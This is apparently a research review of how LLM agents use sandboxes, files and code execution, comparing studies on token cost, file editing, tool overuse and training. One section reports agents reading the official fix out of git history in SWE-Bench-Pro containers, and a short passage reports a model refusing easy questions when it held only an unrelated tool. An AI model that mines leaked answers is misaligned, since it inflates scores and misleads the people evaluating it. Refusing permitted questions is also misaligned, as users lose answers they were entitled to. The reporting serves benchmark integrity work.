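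Moving the documents from the prompt to files raised the average by 14 points, and Cheng and colleagues take this as evidence that agents benefit from having long material in files. But nearly all of the gain comes from Claude and DeepSeek. Without those two, the averages are 44.1% with the documents in the prompt and 44.3% with files. Kimi improved by 10.8 points and GPT-5 barely changed, while MiniMax-M2 and both Qwen models did worse with files. (The losses for MiniMax-M2 and Qwen3-4B are small enough to be chance. Qwen3-Coder's 6.6 points probably aren't.)

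Claude and DeepSeek both scored about 60% with the documents in the prompt and no sandbox, so they can use documents supplied that way. The problem must have come from combining the long prompt with the sandbox. One possible cause is the limit of 131,072 tokens on the whole trajectory, including the prompt. The documents average about 100,000 tokens, which leaves roughly 31,000 for the agent's thinking, commands and output, but Claude's settings allowed it up to 60,000 for thinking alone. An agent that ran out of tokens before writing its answer file would presumably have scored nothing.

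The token limit probably doesn't explain everything. GPT-5 and MiniMax-M2 had the same limit and did well. Without a sandbox, DeepSeek averaged 90,300 tokens per question, including the documents, so it should often have had about 40,000 left. With the documents in files, it needed only 25,400 for an entire run.

The system prompt may also have contributed, because it requires the agent to derive its answer by running code. A program can't read the model's prompt, so if the documents weren't also on the disk, the agent would have had to retype passages into a script before processing them. Counting the runs that hit the limit would help separate these explanations, but Cheng and colleagues don't discuss the limit in connection with the scores.

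The comparison with no sandbox better indicates the benefit of files, because neither column seems to include this kind of breakdown. In that comparison, files and a sandbox together add only two points on average.

Models can also learn to use files better. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-Coder on general tasks whose background material was in files, sometimes mixed with unrelated files. Its score on the benchmark's long documents, stored as files, then rose from 23.9% to 36.1%, although none of the training tasks came from that benchmark.

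### How many tokens do files save?

Files have a clearer advantage in token use. The next table gives the average tokens per question, in thousands, without a sandbox and then with one. The last column averages the other five domains.

| Model | Long documents | Other five domains |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90.3 → 25.4 | 6.3 → 15.4 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 88.4 → 13.6 | 9.5 → 11.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 91.8 → 21.7 | 10.2 → 12.2 |
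| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 102.9 → 12.9 | 1.4 → 8.1 |

On long documents, the sandbox cut token use by a factor of 3.6 to 8. On other tasks, it increased token use in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and domain, because the agent wrote commands and read their output where a direct answer would have been short. The largest saving among the three exceptions was Kimi's in mathematics, where token use fell from 25,700 to 14,900.

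Cheng and colleagues report that the sandbox used 0.5 to 0.8 times as many tokens overall. That figure depends on the mix of tasks, because they sampled the same number of tasks from each domain and the document tasks are by far the longest. Without the document tasks, the sandbox used 1.2 to 5.9 times as many tokens.

The totals also appear to count each token once. An agent's harness sends the whole history back to the model on every turn, so a provider that charges for repeated text would bill a 20-turn run for considerably more. (Many providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed.)

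Using fewer tokens doesn't always make an agent faster. Command output made up 37–51% of the tokens in a trajectory, and a model processes that output much faster than it generates text. Across all the tasks, MiniMax-M2 completed 2.2 times as many questions per minute with the sandbox as without it. Kimi and Qwen3-Coder completed about as many with the sandbox as without it, and DeepSeek completed only 0.6 times as many.

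Some of Qwen3-Coder's eightfold token saving may have come from missing relevant information. Its trajectories averaged 12,900 tokens in total, so it can't have read more than about an eighth of the documents. The benchmark's questions require reasoning across several documents, and the same model did better when the full text was in its prompt.

### Prepared summaries and raw file search

Searching gets harder as the collection grows. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 451 questions about customised websites, including a shop, a forum and a business system. One question is which fields are mandatory on the forum's submission form. The answers are in records of earlier agents' work on those sites. In the larger version, each question comes with about 500 records, totalling 115 million tokens.

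A preliminary test supplied only the records that contained the answer. GPT-5.4-mini answered 65.3% of questions correctly with the full records in its prompt, and 89.7% when it could search them as files through Codex. File access may not explain the whole gap, because the second run used a higher reasoning setting and some records were too long for the model's context window. With only the relevant excerpts and some notes in the prompt, the model reached 86.3%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from cutting the text down, which the agent with files did for itself.

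In the main test, the agent had to find the evidence among all the records and pass it to a smaller model, which wrote the answer. Wu and colleagues compared plain Codex with a version with three additions. Summary files listed each record's goal, starting page and actions, so the agent could pick out a few promising records. A helper script opened a chosen part of a record or searched within it. The third addition was written instructions to begin with the summaries, work fast and avoid broad searches of the raw files.

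| | Plain Codex | With summaries, script and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Raw search commands per question | 21.8 | 1.2 |
| Commands using the summaries or script | n/a | 18.0 |
| Correct answers, larger version | 68.7% | 70.1% |
| Seconds per question, larger version | 186 | 140 |
| Correct answers, smaller version | 69.9% | 74.9% |
| Seconds per question, smaller version | 177 | 108 |

The command counts are for the larger version. The agent still used 19.2 search commands per question, so the additions mostly replaced one kind of search with another. Some of the change came from the agent following instructions that discouraged raw searching. The accuracy gain is statistically significant only in the smaller version, which has 100 records per question.

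The summaries mainly saved time. When Wu and colleagues removed only the summaries, accuracy in the smaller version hardly changed (74.7%), but each question took 155 seconds instead of 108. Removing the written instructions lowered accuracy more, to 70.1%.

Both versions of Codex are slower than a conventional retrieval system, which converts text into numerical vectors and fetches the stored excerpts and notes closest in meaning to the question. Retrieval took 0.3 seconds in the larger version, but only 45.9% of the resulting answers were correct. An operator who needs an answer immediately may still prefer the conventional system.

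### How much of a project does a coding agent read?

Coding agents can often fix a problem after opening very few files. Li and colleagues found that in successful runs on SWE-bench Verified using mini-swe-agent, GPT-5 opened an average of 2.15 files and DeepSeek-V3.2 opened 3.97. GPT-5 opened just one file in 53.8% of its successful runs. These low counts are less surprising given that over 80% of the benchmark's tasks require changes to a single file, and the problem description often hints at which one.

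The researchers then rearranged the projects without changing what the programs did. They routed imports through chains of extra files, renamed the file that needed fixing and placed similar-looking decoys nearby, and moved constants into separate files. Across eight models, the average number of files opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2, and the share of problems solved fell from 66.8% to 49.8%.

Opening more files therefore didn't indicate a better understanding of the project. Li and colleagues found that agents tended to keep exploring when they should have started editing. Results improved when a separate first stage summarised the relevant parts of the project, much as the prepared summaries helped with the website records. The rearranged projects are artificial, though, and few programmers would deliberately put a decoy beside the relevant file.

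Newer models also more often open files by reading a range of lines with `sed -n`. In Badertdinov and Golubev's data, the share of reads done this way in a generic harness jumped from 6.9% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 58.8% with Opus 4.7, and was 57.7% with Opus 5. Among GPT models in the same harness, it rose from 53.6% with GPT-5.4 to 76.4% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

An agent can request a range of lines and still read the whole file. GPT-5.6 Sol may well have done this in one task, when it asked for lines 1 to 800. Opus 5 took smaller steps on the same task, for example by limiting a search to its first 20 matches. It averaged 25.4 exploring and reading actions per run, compared with 4.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models solved the task in all five runs.

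The `sed -n` figures also describe only one command in one harness. Claude Code's reading tool accepts a line range too, so a low share of `sed -n` there doesn't mean agents read whole files. In the audit, the parser's labels for whole-file and partial reads matched the language-model panel's labels every time.

### The harness and the model both shape edits

An agent can change a file by calling an editing tool that the harness provides (a native tool), redirecting a shell command's output into the file, or running a short Python script that replaces a passage in it. Badertdinov and Golubev compared these methods for two models, each in the generic harness and in its maker's own harness. The first three rows are percentages of edits, and the last is a percentage of reads.

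| Method | Opus 4.7, generic harness | Opus 4.7, Claude Code | GPT-5.5, generic harness | GPT-5.5, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits with a native tool | 37.0 | 92.4 | 0.5 | 30.9 |
| Edits by Python script | 4.6 | 0.2 | 69.0 | 54.6 |
| Edits by shell redirection | 24.4 | 5.4 | 14.9 | 7.1 |
| Reads with a native tool | 5.5 | 90.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The edit figures don't add up to 100% because agents also edit in other ways, such as with `sed -i`, which changes a file in place.

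Opus 4.7 mostly adapted to its harness. In Claude Code, it used the native tools for more than 90% of both reads and edits. GPT-5.5 adapted less. Even in Codex, it made over half its edits with Python scripts, and it read files through the shell in both harnesses. Counting only calls to editing tools would miss nearly all of GPT-5.5's edits in the generic harness but very few of Opus 4.7's in Claude Code.

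Agents can edit files in different ways and still complete the same task. On one task in the generic harness, GPT-5.6 Sol made every edit with a Python script, while Opus 5 made 48.4% of its edits by shell redirection. Both succeeded in all five runs.

A tool that doesn't suit the model can waste turns. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* describes a harness whose file-writing tool could only create new files, and only inside the project folder. About 44% of Grok 4.2's calls to it failed. Of the failed calls, 74% were attempts to put a test script in `/tmp`, and the other 26% were attempts to overwrite an existing file. Grok could recover from either mistake by trying again. It also did better with separate tools for viewing and editing than with one tool for both. Turning line numbers off helped Grok too, although most other models did better with them on.

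Text replacement carries a more serious risk. If the passage to be changed occurs three times in a file, a poorly designed tool may change all three without notifying the model. The harness in *Dissecting model behavior* rejects an ambiguous request and prompts the model for a more precise one. After a successful edit, it returns a list of the changed lines, so the model has less need to reopen the file and probably makes fewer reads in a trajectory.

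On SWE-bench Verified, agents often produce a fix in a single edit, as in 70% of Opus 4.6's successful runs and 77% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. They may also write several other files, such as small scripts that reproduce the bug. Claude and Qwen-Coder models usually save such a script and then run it in a separate action. GPT and Gemini models tend to pass the code straight to Python or to write and run the script in one command, so they appear to write fewer files.

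### Answers left in a project's history

An agent without network access can still find answers that are already on the disk. *Dissecting model behavior* found this problem in SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of 731 coding tasks. Each task starts from a version of a project that still has the bug, but the project folder also contains Git's record of other versions. In the public containers, this record could include later versions, including the one with the official fix. An agent could display that fix with ordinary commands such as `git log -p` or `git show`.

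The researchers removed the later versions, left the visible files unchanged and ran the models again. Internet access was off. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by the four most affected models and, for comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Model | Public containers | Later versions removed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75 | 43.39 | −14.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.45 | 50.58 | −6.87 |
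| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67 | 50.01 | −3.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90 | 56.58 | −3.32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00 | 54.50 | +0.50 |

According to the paper's summary, the leak raised scores by up to 6.9%. That figure is the increase for Opus 4.6, in percentage points, but the paper's results show an effect twice as large for Qwen3-Coder Next. Scores for the other 13 models tested, including Gemini, changed by less than two points, which could be ordinary variation between runs.

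The leak was large enough to change rankings. Opus 4.6 scored 3.5 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro in the public containers but 3.9 points lower after the later versions were removed.

The trajectories confirm that some agents saw the answers. In 5.33% of tasks, GPT-5.4 displayed the exact version containing the fix and then solved the task. Opus 4.6 did so in 4.67%. These are minimum figures, because an agent could also see the same change in a longer listing of the history or in a neighbouring version.

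An agent may look at the history for the same legitimate reason programmers do, which is to learn why code looks the way it does. In another experiment, the system prompt told four Qwen models to check a file's history before editing it. Qwen3.6 27B solved 66.81% of tasks in the public containers with this instruction and 51.40% without it. Without the instruction, it solved 49.68% in cleaned containers, from which the later versions had been removed. The experiment didn't test the instruction in the cleaned containers, so some of the increase may have come from legitimate use of the project's older history.

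## When do agents run calculations instead of reasoning in text?

Running code helps agents most when a problem has too many cases to work through in text, or when a small error would make the answer wrong. But agents also run code on problems they can already solve, and in one large test they called tools almost as often on easy questions as on hard ones. Cheng and colleagues' system prompt encouraged models to compute with code rather than in text, so the rates in that study don't measure how often models would do so unprompted. Several of the studies below let the model choose whether to run code.

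### Searching, checking and meeting exact constraints

An agent can use code to find an answer it doesn't know. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) discusses a competition problem that suits a search. The task is to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. A short loop quickly finds 1–6, 2–7 and 6–11.

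An agent can also use code to check an answer it has already reached. For example, after solving an equation in text, it can run code that substitutes the solution into the equation and tests whether the two sides are equal. This catches arithmetic mistakes, but it is less likely to catch a misread question, because the agent will probably write the same misreading into the program.

Other tasks set an exact constraint that is hard to meet in ordinary writing. Cheng and colleagues' medieval history task required three sentences of equal length with no words in common. The first draft failed a checking script the agent had written. The agent then combined political, religious and legal sentences in every possible way and kept the 363 sets that passed, from which it could choose the one that read best.

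That run included a check and a search. The search used Python's `itertools.product`, which isn't among the printed patterns for computation, so the search may not have counted as computation even though it was the clearest calculation in the run.

### How often do models choose to run code?

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues measured this on competition mathematics. They wanted problems for which Python is helpful but not enough, and had GPT-5 pick them out of four existing collections. This gave 1,679 problems, of which they used 1,000 for evaluation. (Two of the researchers labelled a sample of 40 candidates by hand. Both agreed with GPT-5 on 76.2% of the problems it had selected, so perhaps a quarter of the set doesn't fit the description.)

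In one study, seven models had optional access to their makers' code interpreters. Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% of the problems and GPT-5 on 73.7%. Thinking models, which reason at length before answering, ran code on "49.7% more problems" than the others, though it is unclear whether this means percentage points. These figures are shares of problems with at least one call, so they aren't comparable with Cheng and colleagues' 43.4% for mathematics, which is a share of turns. The researchers also chose the problems because code would help solve them.

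All seven models date from 2025, and newer studies tend to count tool calls instead. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics*, from July 2026, allowed up to 15 calls on each of 133 research-level problems. Kimi 2.7 made 1,421 calls, or 10.7 per problem, the second-highest total among 15 systems. Some of these may have been searches of SageMath's documentation rather than calculations.

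Training can make a model rely on code almost completely. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) describes a small model trained to write a brief plan and then reason in code. On competition mathematics, 99.2% of its final answers came from the interpreter's output.

### When code output replaces a derivation

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tested seven models and found that access to code raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%, but the effect varied widely between models. The accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 45.1% to 64.4%, while that of GPT-4.1-mini fell slightly.

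The researchers argue that the written solutions got worse even as the answers improved. For problems with correct final answers, they had GPT-5 compare the solution each model wrote with code to the one it wrote without code. GPT-5 preferred the solution without code in 52.4% of comparisons, averaged across models. Solutions written with code also left out 48.8% of the steps in the reference solutions, compared with 46.2% for those written without code.

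These differences are small, and Claude Opus 4 is an exception. It used code the most, running it on nearly every problem, yet GPT-5 preferred its solutions with code 58.6% of the time. For most models, the preference for solutions without code grew with the number of calls, possibly because harder problems lead to more calls and are also harder to explain.

On the problem of the six integers, Gemini 2.5 Flash began with algebra and found 6–11. It then wrote a script to try all 15 ways of pairing the numbers, which also found 1–6 and 2–7. The model concluded that the output "strongly suggests these are the only solutions". That is correct, but a search with an upper limit can't rule out solutions with larger numbers.

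The code found two sets that the algebra had missed, but it couldn't supply the last step of the proof, and the model left that step out. A little more algebra would have finished the proof. When the smallest number is 7 or more, any two of the products add up to more than the third, so only six values of the smallest number need checking.

It is uncertain how often models use code in place of reasoning. The researchers read the ten most suspicious solutions from each model and found this in 54.3% of them, but that rate applies only to solutions they had selected as likely cases. They also added a sentence to GPT-4.1's prompt telling it to treat code results only as hints. GPT-5 rated the new solutions better than GPT-4.1's usual ones in 52.7% of comparisons, but GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%.

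### Running code while writing a formal proof

A model can't leave out a step this way in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, because Lean's checker rejects any proof with a gap. *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gave models 200 problems at advanced undergraduate and graduate level. In up to 40 turns, a model could run Lean code, search Lean's library of known theorems and submit a proof. Each run either confirmed the proof or returned the errors.

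The best of the 13 entries, Claude Opus 4.5, proved 33.5% of the theorems. Entries that ran more code tended to prove more. The paper's analysis calls this correlation "positive but modest", while its conclusion calls it strong. "Modest" fits the outliers better. GPT-5 ran very little code but came fourth with 17.0%, and Grok 4.1 Fast ran a substantial amount but proved only 4.0%.

With only 13 entries, mostly from late 2025, even a strong correlation wouldn't show that running code caused the success. A better model may both run code more and succeed more often. The number of runs also depends partly on the prompt, which suggested testing up to six versions of a proof in one turn. Still, Ravi and colleagues give a plausible reason why running code could help. Some models spent turn after turn searching the library for theorems that don't exist, while those that ran code early got error messages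 they could act on.

### How much does calculation help on hard problems?

The largest gains come from problems that a program can solve almost entirely. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on puzzles such as colouring a graph or placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The model had to give a valid arrangement or correctly state that none exists. With tools, it had up to eight rounds in a Python sandbox that included solvers, which are programs that search for such arrangements. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models, without and with tools.

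| Model | Harder set (329 puzzles) | Easier set (266 puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9 → 80.9 | 87.6 → 91.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5 → 70.5 | 75.2 → 89.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7 → 72.9 | 84.2 → 91.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.5 → 41.3 | 82.7 → 71.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5 → 36.5 | 69.2 → 71.4 |

The abstract gives a mean gain of 28 points with tools on the harder set, which is consistent with the results for the six models the paper treats as its frontier group. The mean for all 12 models is about 20. Sonnet's gain is unusually large partly because it ran without extended thinking, so the solver did work that other models could attempt in text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost almost 11 points on the easier puzzles when it had tools.

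When Pati and colleagues rescored the recorded runs as if they had stopped after four rounds instead of eight, accuracy fell by up to 37 points. But the models were run with an eight-round limit and might have submitted sooner under a shorter one.

Research-level mathematics depends less on search, and the gains from tools are smaller. In the SageMath study, all 15 systems did better with tools, by an average of 9.7 points. GPT-5.5 scored highest, rising from 67.7% to 75.2%. Qwen 3.7-Max gained the most, from 42.1% to 69.9%, and Kimi the least, at 1.5 points. The researchers selected problems that SageMath could plausibly help with, so the average gain would probably be lower across mathematics as a whole.

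A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed a bigger difference on the 100 questions in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), which often draw on recent research. It answered 68 correctly with web search but no code, and 90 when it could also run code. Its reasoning effort was higher in the second run, so code may not account for the whole gain. In the first run, the model gave no answer to 16 questions, often because it had used up its tokens on repeated web searches.

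### Do models call tools when they need them?

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,319 grade-school word problems. Each model first answered every question eight times without tools. The researchers called a question simple for a model if the model answered it correctly at least four times, and complex otherwise. They then gave each model a Python interpreter and let it decide when to use it.

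Models made an average of 0.93 tool calls per simple question, although they could usually answer without any. The six commercial and other leading models averaged only 0.53, but they made only slightly more calls on complex questions (0.58), so they weren't saving the tool for problems where they needed it.

Having the tool also seemed to make the six leading models less accurate on simple questions, where their accuracy fell from 93.2% to 86.4%. On complex questions, it rose from 16.4% to 46.0%. Part of both changes is an artefact, because the researchers sorted the questions into simple and complex using the same scores they used as the baseline. A question that a model got right by luck counts as simple, and its score will tend to fall on any second test.

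Some of the baselines are also hard to believe. Only 360 of the word problems counted as simple for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 1,092 for Llama 3.2-3B, a far weaker model. A problem with the prompt or the scoring seems more likely than a weakness in arithmetic. The call counts are therefore better evidence than the changes in accuracy.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, looked for the cause inside the model. They wrote 2,700 test tasks, ranging from adding 20 and 20 to arithmetic with trillions, and from naming the capital of France to answering questions about invented places. They gave six open-weight models a suitable tool for each task. On the 750 easy single-step tasks, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls, nearly two per task.

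The researchers then recorded each model's hidden state (the numbers it computes internally as it reads a prompt) just before it began to answer. They trained a simple classifier to predict from these numbers whether the model would fail without a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier gave the first a higher score 89–96% of the time, depending on the model.

This doesn't quite establish that models detect when they need a tool, because the classifier could be picking up other differences between hard and easy tasks, such as the size of the numbers or the type of question. But it still worked reasonably well among tasks of the same difficulty, which suggests it wasn't only separating hard tasks from easy ones.

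The signal was useful in any case. The researchers used it to choose the opening words of the model's reply, either "I can solve this directly without using a tool" or a statement that it needed one. This reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points. Telling models that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly reduced calls by about as much but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points, because the models also stopped using tools on hard tasks. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) also finds a gap between recognising the need for a tool and acting on it.

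A tool can affect an answer even if the model never calls it. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. Without tools, the models answered 98.2% correctly. When the researchers added a tool on the same subject that couldn't answer the question, such as one for looking up current astronomical data, accuracy fell to 63.5%.

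Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy dropped from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. Given a weather tool, it declined to identify an anemometer (an instrument that measures wind speed), saying it could provide only weather information. Grok 4.1 Fast answered every question correctly. A short instruction explaining that tools are optional raised Flash-Lite's accuracy to 64.4% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 38.0% to 83.6%.

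This may help explain Zeng and colleagues' results. They attribute the lost accuracy to the extra text that tool calls add to the conversation, but GLM-4.6 lost five points on simple questions even though it made only 0.09 calls per question. Having the tool available, or the prompt that came with it, could have changed its answers. A general-purpose shell might do less harm than the tools in Paturi and colleagues' experiment, since it gives the model no reason to think it should answer only one kind of question.

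### When is a calculation worth its cost?

Zeng and colleagues give a simple rule. A call is worth making if

P(correct with tool) − P(correct without) > extra cost of the call ÷ value of a correct answer.

If a correct answer is worth a dollar and a tool call costs a cent, the call is worth making only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than one percentage point. It can't do that on a question the model already gets right 99.5% of the time, but it could raise the chance by much more on one of Pati and colleagues' harder puzzles.

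In the SageMath study, the benefit of tool access varied widely between models. Kimi made 1,421 calls and got two more answers right than it did without tools. GPT-5.5 gained ten correct answers, using about 34,000 tokens per problem. MiniMax-M3 gained 23 but used 16 times as many tokens per problem as GPT-5.5. Dividing each model's total tokens by its extra correct answers gives about 450,000 tokens per extra answer for GPT-5.5 and more than 3 million for MiniMax-M3.

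The increase in tokens can be misleading by itself. Qwen used 99 times as many tokens with tools as without, largely because its direct answers were so short, and it solved 37 more problems. (Most sandbox calculations add little processor time or memory, so the main cost is usually the model's own tokens.)

A check that confirms a correct answer doesn't raise a benchmark score, so it counts as waste in these figures. It may still be worth running for someone who has no other way to verify the answer.

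Training affects whether models avoid unnecessary calculations. Zeng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward for correct answers only, and its tool calls on AIME problems rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per question. They then trained it further with a small penalty for each call. On the grade-school problems, calls fell from 2.2 to 0.3 per question and accuracy stayed at 92%, so nearly all the dropped calls had been unnecessary. On AIME 2024, calls fell from 4.5 to 2.3 per question and accuracy fell from 40.0% to 35.8%. That drop in accuracy could be chance, since the test has only 30 questions, but the penalty may also have removed some calculations the model needed.

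## Do more capable models use the sandbox differently?

More capable models do use the sandbox differently, but not in one consistent direction. The weakest model in Cheng and colleagues' experiment took the most turns and rarely did anything recognisable with files or calculations. In newer studies, stronger models sometimes take fewer actions than weaker ones and sometimes more. A model's training and its reasoning-effort setting seem to matter at least as much as its general ability.

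### Six strong models and one weak one

Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B, the smallest of their seven models, with the average of the other six (the strong group). The table also lists Qwen3-Coder-30B, one of those six, separately. Each percentage is the share of turns with at least one operation of that kind.

| | External resources | Files | Computation | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
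| Six "strong" models | 6.2% | 21.1% | 12.5% | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 5.7% | 24.1% | 11.1% | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 23.7 |

The researchers conclude that the weak model, Qwen3-4B, "wanders", taking nearly twice as many turns as the strong models and accomplishing less. That may well be true, but the per-turn rates exaggerate the difference because Qwen3-4B spreads its work over more turns. If the rates pool all turns, multiplying them by the turns per task gives about 2.7 file turns per task for the strong models and 0.7 for Qwen3-4B. The gap in file use then shrinks from sevenfold per turn to about fourfold per task, and the gap in computation shrinks from about fourfold to about twofold.

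A few runaway runs could also produce these figures. If one task in five reached the limit of 100 turns and the others averaged 4.6, the overall average would still be 23.7, and the runaway runs would account for 84% of the turns. The rates would then mostly reflect an agent stuck in a loop on some tasks, rather than one that wanders on every task. Cheng and colleagues don't report how much run length varied.

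The comparison is also nearly circular, because "strong" here means gaining from the sandbox, and a model that can't operate the tools will neither use them much nor benefit from them. The only weak model is Qwen3-4B, so the comparison can't separate its peculiarities from traits that weak models share.

Nor is Qwen3-4B clearly the weaker model when neither has a sandbox. It beat Qwen3-Coder-30B by 46.0% to 26.0% in mathematics and by 56.4% to 48.7% in chemistry, and was within about a point of it in physics and instruction following. It was further behind in biomedicine and far behind on long documents. Yet Qwen3-Coder used the sandbox much like the rest of the strong group. It is a coding model, and in the same kind of sandbox it solved 45.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 11.2% for Qwen3-4B. The contrast in the table may therefore reflect training for tool use more than general ability.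 (The models differ in size too, so the comparison can't fully separate the two.)

### Training the weak model

If Qwen3-4B mainly lacked practice with tools, practice should change how it uses them. Cheng and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well.

The training tasks were questions about ordinary texts, including encyclopedia articles, fiction, news and academic tests. None were programming tasks or came from the benchmarks. The researchers stored the source material as files in the sandbox, so the model had to open them to answer. They split long texts into several files and mixed short ones with unrelated files.

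The model made eight attempts at each task. The reward depended only on the final answer, not on whether the model opened files or ran calculations. Multiple-choice answers were scored on whether they were correct, and open answers on word overlap with a reference answer. A run that reached the turn or token limit without submitting an answer earned no reward. Training took 150 steps of eight tasks each, or 9,600 attempts in all.

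| Qwen3-4B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| External resources, share of turns | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| Files, share of turns | 2.9% | 7.3% |
| Computation, share of turns | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| Turns per task | 23.7 | 7.0 |
| External turns per task | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| File turns per task | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Computation turns per task | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The last three rows multiply the rates by the number of turns. Cheng and colleagues take the higher rates as evidence that the model learned to use the sandbox's capabilities more. Per task, though, it worked with files and ran calculations slightly less often than before. Those two rates rose because the model dropped about 17 turns per task, nearly all of which had matched none of the patterns and were probably wasted. Only external resource use increased per task. (All this again assumes pooled rates.)

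The shorter runs produced better answers. After training, the model's accuracy with the sandbox rose from 32.5% to 53.3% in mathematics and from 49.3% to 63.3% in chemistry, and it also rose in the other four domains. The trained model did better with the sandbox than without it in all six domains. By the paper's definition it had become a strong model, although its file rate was still less than a third of Qwen3-Coder's.

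Some of the improvement may have come from the model learning to finish its runs. Before training, Qwen3-4B was 13.5 points worse at mathematics with the sandbox than without it, perhaps because many runs never produced an answer. Withholding the reward from unfinished runs strongly encourages a model to stop in time. The paper doesn't report how many runs were unfinished before and after training, which would test this explanation.

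The researchers also varied the training. The next table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy with the sandbox after each version.

| Training | Mathematics | Chemistry | Biomedicine | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 49.3% | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| General texts, no sandbox | 33.1% | 50.4% | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| General texts in the prompt, with sandbox | 37.7% | 58.4% | 16.6% | 16.2% |
| General texts as files, with sandbox | 53.3% | 63.3% | 13.2% | 12.8% |
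| Mathematics problems, with sandbox | 51.0% | 60.0% | 13.6% | 15.2% |
| Software problems, with sandbox | 36.5% | 47.8% | 9.2% | 17.4% |

Training on the same texts without a sandbox hardly changed the mathematics score, so practice inside the sandbox mattered. Reading stories and news articles from files helped about as much as practising mathematics problems, which suggests the model was mostly learning how to work in the sandbox. However, putting the texts in the prompt rather than in files led to higher scores in biomedicine and on software tasks.

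Training in the sandbox also changed how Qwen3-4B answered without one. Its use of phrases such as "let's verify" rose from about 20 to 37 per response, and its mathematics score without tools rose from 46.0% to 51.0%. The researchers suggest that the model kept the habit of checking its work from the sandbox, where every action gets feedback.

Qwen3-Coder, which received a third as many training steps, barely changed its behavior. Its file rate rose from 24.1% to 24.4% and its turns per task from 9.5 to 10.0, so its gain on long documents seems to have come from using files more effectively rather than more often.

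### Larger and smaller models from the same family

Comparing several sizes of one company's model is a cleaner test, because they usually share more of their training. Fan and colleagues did this with Nemotron-3. With the full set of tools, the 30-, 120- and 550-billion-parameter versions solved 25.2%, 44.0% and 65.8% of SWE-bench Verified, respectively.

Here the weakest model had much shorter trajectories than the strongest, with a median of 40 turns compared with 74. It often stopped early, ending 27.8% of its runs without editing a file, compared with 2.4% for the largest model. Qwen3-4B's long trajectories are therefore not typical of weak models.

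The harness had an optional feature that asked the model to keep a written plan and added the plan to every prompt. Removing this feature had opposite effects on the two models' run lengths. The 30-billion-parameter model's median run fell from 40 turns to 5, and 68.6% of its runs ended without an edit. The 550-billion-parameter model's median run grew from 74 turns to 108, mostly because it did more checking after editing the code. Its success rate was two percentage points higher without the plan, which could be chance.

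When the models had only a shell, the stronger model's largest edit in a run grew from a median of 18 lines to 54, while the smallest model's shrank from 26 to 13. This supports the idea that a strong model makes fewer calls partly because it writes longer commands.

General coding ability doesn't guarantee skill with the shell. Mistral-Medium-3.5 solved 68.6% of SWE-bench Verified with the full tools, slightly more than the largest Nemotron. With only a shell, Mistral's score fell to 45.4%, while Nemotron's rose to 69.4%. Fan and colleagues warn that size is an imperfect proxy for capability because models also differ in training and practice with the shell.

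*Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is a newer comparison of 27 models on 191 tasks, most of them outside programming, such as checking an expense claim against a photographed receipt and a company's rules. Every model had the same harness and 27 tools for working with documents, images, audio and calculations.

Among models whose size is public, size was related to success but not to any particular way of calling tools. Within a family, the better-performing models usually made fewer calls and did less work that yielded nothing new. To measure this, people solved each task and mapped the facts and intermediate results that an agent might need. A call counts as effective if it obtains one of these for the first time or prepares for a call that does. On one task, GPT-6.1 Sol took three steps and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 15. Both got the right answer, with two effective steps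 each.

This measure penalizes careful agents because confirming a fact with a second tool earns no credit, and the map may leave out some useful exploration. A low share of effective calls can therefore mean either that an agent was lost or that it was checking its work.

### Newer models and higher reasoning effort

The newest GPT model in Badertdinov and Golubev's coding data takes about half as many actions as its predecessors, but the Claude Opus models show no such trend. The table gives each model's average number of actions on the same 110 Python tasks in the same generic harness.

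| Model | Reasoning effort | Actions per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Medium | 24.4 |
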